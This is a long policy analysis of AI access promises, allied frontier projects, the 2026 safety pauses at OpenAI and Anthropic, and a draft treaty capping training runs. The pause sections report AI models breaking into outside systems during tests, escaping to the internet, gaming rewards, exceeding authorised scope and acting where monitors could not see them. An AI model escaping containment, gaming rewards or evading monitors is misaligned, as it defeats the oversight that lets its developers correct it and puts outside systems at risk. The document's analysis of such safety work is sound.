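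The direct cost of the episode was probably small, because other Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from the best model and 80 from the one before it. Losing the best model for 18 days would cost it about 1. If it lost every American model for a year and had to rely on free ones worth 60, it would lose 40. If a government puts the chance of such a year at 10%, its expected loss is 4 a year, which would not justify a national program costing 30. But a cut-off may be most likely during a war or trade dispute, when losing access would do the most harm, so this average understates the danger.

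Washington treated Taiwan more harshly but on clearer terms, since Taiwan knew it would keep American protection if it stopped its nuclear work. No ally had done anything to cause the June 2026 order, and none could have prevented it by behaving differently. Leicht (2026) concludes in *The Moonshot* that Washington had a domestic cybersecurity problem and the allies were "collateral damage". An unpredictable cut-off gives a country a reason to want its own program.

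Buying from several American developers would not have solved the problem either. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### A joint project by smaller powers

Seven months before the June order, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that mid-sized economies pool chips, researchers and data in a partnership like the aircraft maker Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN. Members would share costs and decisions, and all would have guaranteed access to the models. They projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Their plan relied on five large European computing centres, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips by 2027.

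It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This figure is weak evidence of how many would leave an American employer, because it includes people who moved to the United States long ago.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates a much higher price, around $500 billion over four years. He says his numbers could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident about their order of magnitude.

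| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips, and data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Cheaper electricity and other payments to limit a political backlash | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned compute at the start | 25 |
| Energy, power plants and grid improvements | 13 |
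| Foreign AI agents to help write code | 3 |

The European centres in the blueprint would have about a sixth as many chips as Leicht's project. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership could make up for this with better methods and a narrower focus, and point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Leicht replies that the famous low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not years of experiments. Events since then support Leicht's view. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, told The Decoder that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

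Besides money, the project would need Nvidia's chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. Leicht proposes that members respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American chipmakers need. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. American protection helped keep South Korea from building nuclear weapons, and it could also keep the country out of a rival AI project.

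A cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier is a sensible response to interruptions in access, though a poor one to permanent exclusion. Leicht thinks it would be pointless as a response to any cut-off. If Washington withholds the best models, a follower has nothing to copy and second place is little use, and if Washington keeps selling them, buying is cheaper. This is too strict, because in June the best models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and a country with a decent model on its own computers could have kept its hospitals and ministries running on it. *Import Imperatives* recommends a fallback for roughly this purpose.

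In *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 article from Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even reliable access gives Sweden no say in how a developer trains or tests its models, but that joining a partnership would. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers. New methods also let data centres in several countries work on the same training run, though nobody has demonstrated the newest of them at the scale of the largest models. They concede that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, and that a partnership would not automatically be safer.

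A successful partnership would be a setback in one respect for anyone who hopes that states will forgo frontier AI, because it would add another developer to the race. Leicht doesn't expect this to happen, because few cabinets would stake $500 billion on what they regard as a speculative technology. Allies may therefore continue without a frontier program because of the cost, even when they don't trust access to foreign models as a substitute.

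### The Emirati bargain

The United Arab Emirates negotiated for chips as well as access to models. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, and members of the US Congress feared that American technology would reach China through G42. The company began replacing its Chinese hardware in 2023 and then sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies gave security commitments to the US and UAE governments.

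In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised tighter protection against the diversion of chips and financing for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

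The announced terms did not require the Emirates to stop training models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released new versions of its Falcon models in December 2024 and May 2025. In September 2025, G42 and a state-backed university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates had removed Chinese machines but was still using a Chinese model. No hardware agreement could easily prevent this, because the model was free to download.

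The Emirati models were also getting smaller. Falcon 180B had 180 billion parameters in 2023, while the largest of the May 2025 models had 34 billion. The cost of keeping up was driving companies away from the frontier everywhere, so the decline in size should not be credited to the bargain.

The United States got some control over where the chips went and a partner that gave up Huawei's equipment, while the Emirates got chips, capital and a data centre industry. The uranium that the United States sold to Sweden came with a ban on weapons use, but the Emirates gave up only a supplier and kept their national AI program.

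Chips are a more secure substitute for a national program than access to a hosted model. If the United States stopped selling them, those already in Abu Dhabi would keep running, and they would still be useful with a free model. This protection is incomplete because American companies, which must obey US government orders, will operate or rent much of the new capacity.

### Promises closer to a guarantee

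A nuclear guarantee had to persuade a state that it would be safe without the bomb. A promise to supply AI services is weaker, but it may be enough for Sweden, which has no frontier program to lose. If the supplier broke its promise, Sweden would be roughly where it would have been anyway, apart from the cost of switching. China would have to give up several developers and would find it hard to rebuild them if the promise failed. It would therefore need a much stronger promise, and people who work on AI governance have suggested three kinds.

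Under the simplest arrangement, leading states would share the benefits of advanced AI with states that agree to stop risky development. "Chips for Peace" takes this approach, and the benefits could include money, medicines, model access or chips. A government would have to make the promise, since the June order showed that a company cannot guarantee access against its own government's wishes. If the recipient cheated, the supplier could cut it off at once. If the supplier cheated, the recipient could only restart a program that might by then be years behind. Ukraine faced the same imbalance after it handed over its warheads in exchange for the Budapest assurances.

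Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from a partner's markets, factories and goodwill, and could gain 30 once by breaking its promise of access. Ignoring any discount for later years, the leader benefits more from keeping the promise if it expects the relationship to last more than three years. If its AI later replaces most of what the partner supplies, the yearly gain might fall to 1, and the relationship would have to last more than thirty years. The promise therefore becomes less reliable as the leader's AI improves. Delivering chips and models early would help, because the leader could not easily take them back, but a state that already had them could also restart its own program more easily.

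A second approach is to share control. Several states would own the most advanced project together, and no member could start a large training run or use the system against another without the others' consent. Each member would make commitments to the others and hold something they needed. Leicht suggests that members of his coalition irrevocably commit most of their money and computing. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else.

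Shared control could last longer than shared benefits because it is meant to stop any one member from getting far ahead. But a host country that seized the data centre, or a member that copied the model, would no longer need the others' votes. The partners would have to cut off the defector's chips and staff before it could use its lead. The two states that matter most have not offered to share control. The trusted partners idea at the G7 would have given allies permission to use American models but no vote on how developers build them.

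Under the third proposal, a state that built a superintelligence would train it not to attack, disarm or coerce other states, and would let them check the training. Unlike a treaty promise, this constraint would not depend on that state still needing its partners, so in principle it could hold even if the state became far more powerful than the others.

In practice it is the hardest of the three to trust. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the owner of a superintelligence could likewise keep a second, unrestricted version in secret. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in cyber tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had never seen risks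 of autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting. Other states would need to inspect the model's training, its finished parameters and every place where a copy might run before the system became powerful enough to make their objections irrelevant. To allow this, the leader would have to open its most closely guarded project to its rivals.

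## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The leading developers would lose far more than 01.AI did by leaving the frontier, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work over safety fears, without a government order. Each company named the problems it wanted to fix before resuming, and neither gave up trying to build more capable models.

| Company | What it halted | Trigger | How long |
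|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of the same kind | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Break-ins by its models during tests | Running again by 31 August |
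| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | The same | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, but a higher safety standard | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

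A second worry concerned Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and its own safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Most of the company's work continued, including smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products.

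Before restarting the large run, OpenAI wanted stronger isolation of its models from the internet, wider monitoring, and better evidence that the models behaved as intended. Under the new rules, staff are expected to halt an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only dollar estimate covers just the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost time surely mattered more to a company with tens of billions in revenue.

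OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In one simulated test with decoy targets, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, but Astra never did.

About three weeks after the restart, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that, according to the company, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI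 fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October.

The pause had been public since September, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The September escape suggests that the August pause ended before the work was done, though the second pause brought to light problems that nobody would have looked for without it.

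OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a release costs a company sales but does not by itself stop work on the next model.

### Anthropic's halts, and the delay to its next model

Anthropic had been interrupting its training since the start of the year. In February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product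 features.

The summer halts followed three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier training environments. It resumed the tests once it had a monitor that could block escape attempts in real time and its partners had agreed to rules such as checking that a test environment was sealed.

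On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's parameters and better evidence that the model would behave as intended, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this work would make up some of the lost time.

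Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It also gives the best reason to believe the delay was real, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors.

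Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The actual delay would be much shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The speeds here are invented:

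| Speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore holds back little progress today and would hold back more as self-improvement sped up, which is a sensible design. But a 14-day pause can delay research by at most 14 days, and the rule exempts safety and security research. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Sweden's defence researchers showed how far such an exemption can be stretched.

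### Calls for a slower pace

By mid-August, people across the industry had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described all the frontier companies as having joined forces to sign it, and said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, in favour of more coordination. It added that a company could put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions without outside help, but that slowing the whole field would need governments.

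Amodei took up the second idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

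He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six weeks are 6% to 12% of that time.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

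On 29 September Trump accepted something weaker, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Amodei welcomed it because it includes steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Those evaluators are the likeliest remedy for the problem that Tech Trenches raised. However, the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far given them less than the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

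In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei also calls for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and some control over the pace of the frontier. A regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous. He calls the proposal "an early outline", so it is a long way from a vote. He backs three existing bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, but as ways of restraining China, and American developers could support all three without slowing down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

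Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the second essay the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. This would limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances, which makes it potentially the more radical idea, although "flexible" is vague.

### Stopping for longer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have before developing more capable models. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 to avoid slowing its development. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

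The companies' short leads explain the change. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six weeks keeps its whole lead if every rival pauses too. If it pauses alone, it loses almost half of a three-month lead, or between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese rival.

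But rivals are only part of Amodei's case. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped together. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every developer, and suspects he would not. If that suspicion is right, an agreement with China would remove one obstacle to a long stop, but Anthropic would still be unwilling to join it.

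Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Neither promise mentions what competitors do, so as written, either company might stop alone. In practice, each company would have to decide whether its own product was too unsafe to continue, and its revenue would depend on the answer. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, who invested $81.3 billion when it listed in November.

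The 2026 pauses did not test these promises. Every condition for resuming was work the company's own engineers could complete, such as sealing a network or fixing a training task. The pauses did little to lower V, the program's value to the company, and may even have raised it by making the next model safer to sell. Sweden's parliament also postponed a decision on the bomb in 1958, and by the time that delay ended, the public and the armed forces had lost interest. Demand for OpenAI's models, by contrast, persisted through its pauses.

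F. W. de Klerk could dismantle South Africa's bombs without waiting for anyone else to stop, and no competing South African program was waiting to hire the engineers. Amodei could close Anthropic's frontier work if his board and shareholders let him, but he could not close OpenAI's. He notes that even an agreement between companies to slow down may run into legal trouble without government support. The American government could order all of its developers to stop at once, which would solve the problem within the United States. But it could not make China stop, just as Anthropic cannot make OpenAI stop, and Trump's reply in September suggests that he already sees the situation that way.

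## A draft treaty and the US–China talks

Neither Anthropic nor the American government can make everyone else stop, which is the usual argument for a treaty. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a full draft of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles and lists precedents for them, many from the NPT. Governments are far from signing anything like it. In autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither accepted a limit on training.

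### What the draft forbids

Members would promise not to build artificial superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft limits the size of training runs, and any unauthorised run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The size of a run is the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, it uses.

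| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned |

The draft treaty would ban training runs of a trillion trillion operations or more, a limit below what leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. It is deliberately low because better methods get more out of the same computing power every year. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

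The NPT contains no such number. It forbids most members from making a bomb but does not cap how far they may enrich uranium, an omission that has fed the long dispute over Iran. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical cap. Such a cap gives governments less to argue about, although the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

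The NPT also lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the draft would apply the same ban to every country. But the United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts when both agree, so the two rivals could later loosen the limits without the consent of the other countries that had accepted them.

### Limits on research

A cap on computing power alone would not hold AI back for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as many today, or 2.4 × 10²⁶.

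The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many sites, and improvements in AI chips and chip manufacturing. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each government would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

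The NPT, by contrast, protects every member's right to research nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The closest nuclear parallels are outside the NPT. A 1946 American law made information about building atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1994 several governments set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. This is probably the better model, because it gave people with dangerous knowledge a reason to cooperate.

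This is the weakest part of the draft. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to an estimate the draft cites. Its inventors at Google were working on machine translation, the kind of specific application the draft would permit. A ban on pursuing general methods would not stop a translation team from discovering one by accident.

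Still, an imperfectly enforced ban could achieve a lot. Most researchers want a legal job and a published record, and banned work would offer neither. If the ban slowed improvement from 3x a year to 1.5x a year, five years of progress would multiply the effect of a permitted training run by about 8 instead of 243.

### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. The register would list the chips' locations and, where possible, their serial numbers. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners of large data centres could keep them, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored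 site and use them remotely.

The NPT's safeguards are similar, but the treaty does not require its five nuclear-armed members to accept them. The MIRI draft would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's most valuable data centres. That is closer to START, the 1991 treaty under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's missile bases.

Large clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. These are the drafters' own estimates:

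| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the banned level | Target date for registering | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Intelligence agencies can probably locate it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be a challenge |

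### Is AI easier to monitor than centrifuges?

A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs only about 30 kilowatts, because efficient centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit of enrichment work and a bomb takes about 5,000 units. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, more than 2,000 times as much. It also needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. The claim that AI is easier to monitor therefore looks right for large data centres.

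A cluster of 1,000 chips needs less than a megawatt of power, an amount many ordinary factories use, and could exceed the limit in 12 days. But it would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2024 and 2025. The low limit therefore gives inspectors a margin, because a cheat could be well above it and still far from the frontier.

Existing stocks of chips are a bigger problem. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that the chips in China were equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s. If 1% of them were unregistered and a government could link them together, the equivalent of 36,000 H100s could carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Inspectors in South Africa had the same difficulty accounting for waste uranium. The closest thing to a real test of chip tracking is American export enforcement, which failed to stop large-scale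 smuggling to China. Inspectors with access to sales records and factories should do better, but only if the government being inspected cooperates.

Inspectors would also have to determine what the chips they found were being used for. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so linking the chips with slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras and power meters, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If none of these measures gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

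Some of these technical claims have been tested far more than others. Inspectors have counted and sealed physical objects for decades in arms control. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, and inspectors watched Soviet and American missile factories for thirteen years. Outside analysts already track many large data centres. But nobody has shown that the controls on how chips are used would work against a government determined to cheat. In 2024, one estimate cited in the draft put tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips two to five years away, and a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Under their timetable, the United States and China would not test methods for checking chip use until the third stage, after years of building trust.

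Better algorithms would weaken the system over time. If the ban on research failed completely, after five years 16 unregistered chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. Splitting training across many small sites would also make it harder to detect, though each extra site would add a risk of exposure. If each of 20 secret sites had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one within a year.

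Informers may matter as much as satellites in detecting violations. Taiwan's nuclear weapons program ended after a colonel told the CIA about it. Unlike the NPT, the draft treaty would protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum.

### How much detection is enough?

Inspections could deter cheating on a treaty even if they missed most violations, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state values compliance at 40, a successful secret program at 100, and getting caught at −50. With a 30% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 55 on average, so the state cheats. With a 50% chance, cheating is worth 25, so the state complies. The state would comply at any chance of discovery above 40%.

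This is enough for a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival, but not for the MIRI researchers, who think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so one missed project would defeat the purpose. But a leader who shared that belief would have little reason to cheat. The most dangerous member is a government that signs under pressure or for advantage and privately thinks the danger is exaggerated.

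The inspection rules would make such a member hard to catch. If one side suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The draft also allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, which are the obvious places to hide a secret program.

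A government that suspected a violation but could not get an inspection would have to rely on its own spies, withdraw from the treaty, or use the draft's last resort, "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and members would agree in advance not to retaliate against justified ones. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil.

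The treaty may also need rewriting, by its drafters' own account. They judged it technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, because the models of 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that once models could, governments would have to police how people used them as well as how developers trained new ones. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that AI was already speeding up AI research. A treaty signed now would have to control how existing models are run, which is far more intrusive than controlling training, and it is unclear whether anyone knows how to do it.

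### States that stay out, and states that leave

According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years. The draft therefore aims to cover every country. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, and could later cut off their access to rented computing and hosted models. If this failed, sanctions and then Protective Actions would follow. The NPT also requires inspections on nuclear exports, but it doesn't authorise force against states outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, so they didn't violate it by building nuclear weapons.

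Continued access to chips would be a reward for joining, much as access to reactors was under the NPT. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, could be included through a special arrangement, since it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a member of the agency.

Leaving the AI agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT, whose members need to give only three months' notice. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. But a great power that had decided to race would have no reason to give up the chips and equipment it needed. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China each disable the other's data centres, or putting important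 AI infrastructure in other countries.

### When should the limit end?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how eight earlier agreements, or pairs of agreements, dealt with ending.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START | 15 and 10 years, extendable | 6 and 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended New START |
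| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least | 2 years | Japan |
| NPT | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 3 | United States, twice |
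| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but the treaty's text says three. None of the eight specifies what must be achieved for the agreement to end. They mostly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave. The states that left the arms treaties wanted to do what those treaties forbade. Japan wanted more warships, North Korea wanted the bomb, and the United States wanted missile defences.

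Finke argues that an AI treaty needs a way to lift its limits, because permanent limits would also sacrifice AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the limits once researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. Finke asks who would judge whether these conditions had been met. Governments might reject an expert panel's verdict, and companies with money at stake would work to pass whatever test the treaty set, whether or not the risk had fallen.

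In one of Finke's examples, researchers paid people to try to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. In about 3,000 hours, nobody got a harmful answer to all ten test questions. The researchers then opened the system to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had used the first trial as its condition for raising the limit would have raised it too early.

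Finke recommends postponing the question. The limits would apply at once for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. His model is the ozone treaties, in which governments first committed themselves to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits first because AI moves so much faster.

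This is a sensible way to start before everyone agrees on the danger. But a fixed end date makes it easy for any member to get out by refusing to extend the agreement and waiting. Finke notes that developers might spend the last years preparing to race. That happened with warships, when the naval limits expired at the end of 1936 and Britain began building two new battleships the next day. He suggests giving a smaller group of members the power to continue the agreement. The NPT kept any single country from blocking an extension by letting a majority decide what should happen after 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

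### Why four months' notice?

Finke also recommends that a member be able to leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten that member. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Members need to be free of the limit by the time the data centre is ready, or the outsider could overtake them. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

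The right notice period depends on the scenario. If the danger is a member that wants to race, a short period gives the others little time to react. A member that kept 100,000 H100s could carry out a run a hundred times over the limit within 12 days of its notice expiring. Twelve months' notice and the surrender of chips would guard against this much better, but would keep members bound by the treaty while an outsider caught up. Finke worries most about the outsider, while the MIRI researchers worry most about the member that leaves. Finke says he would drop the right to withdraw altogether if no outsider could reach the frontier. In practice the United States and China are the most likely to race, so the longer period seems wiser.

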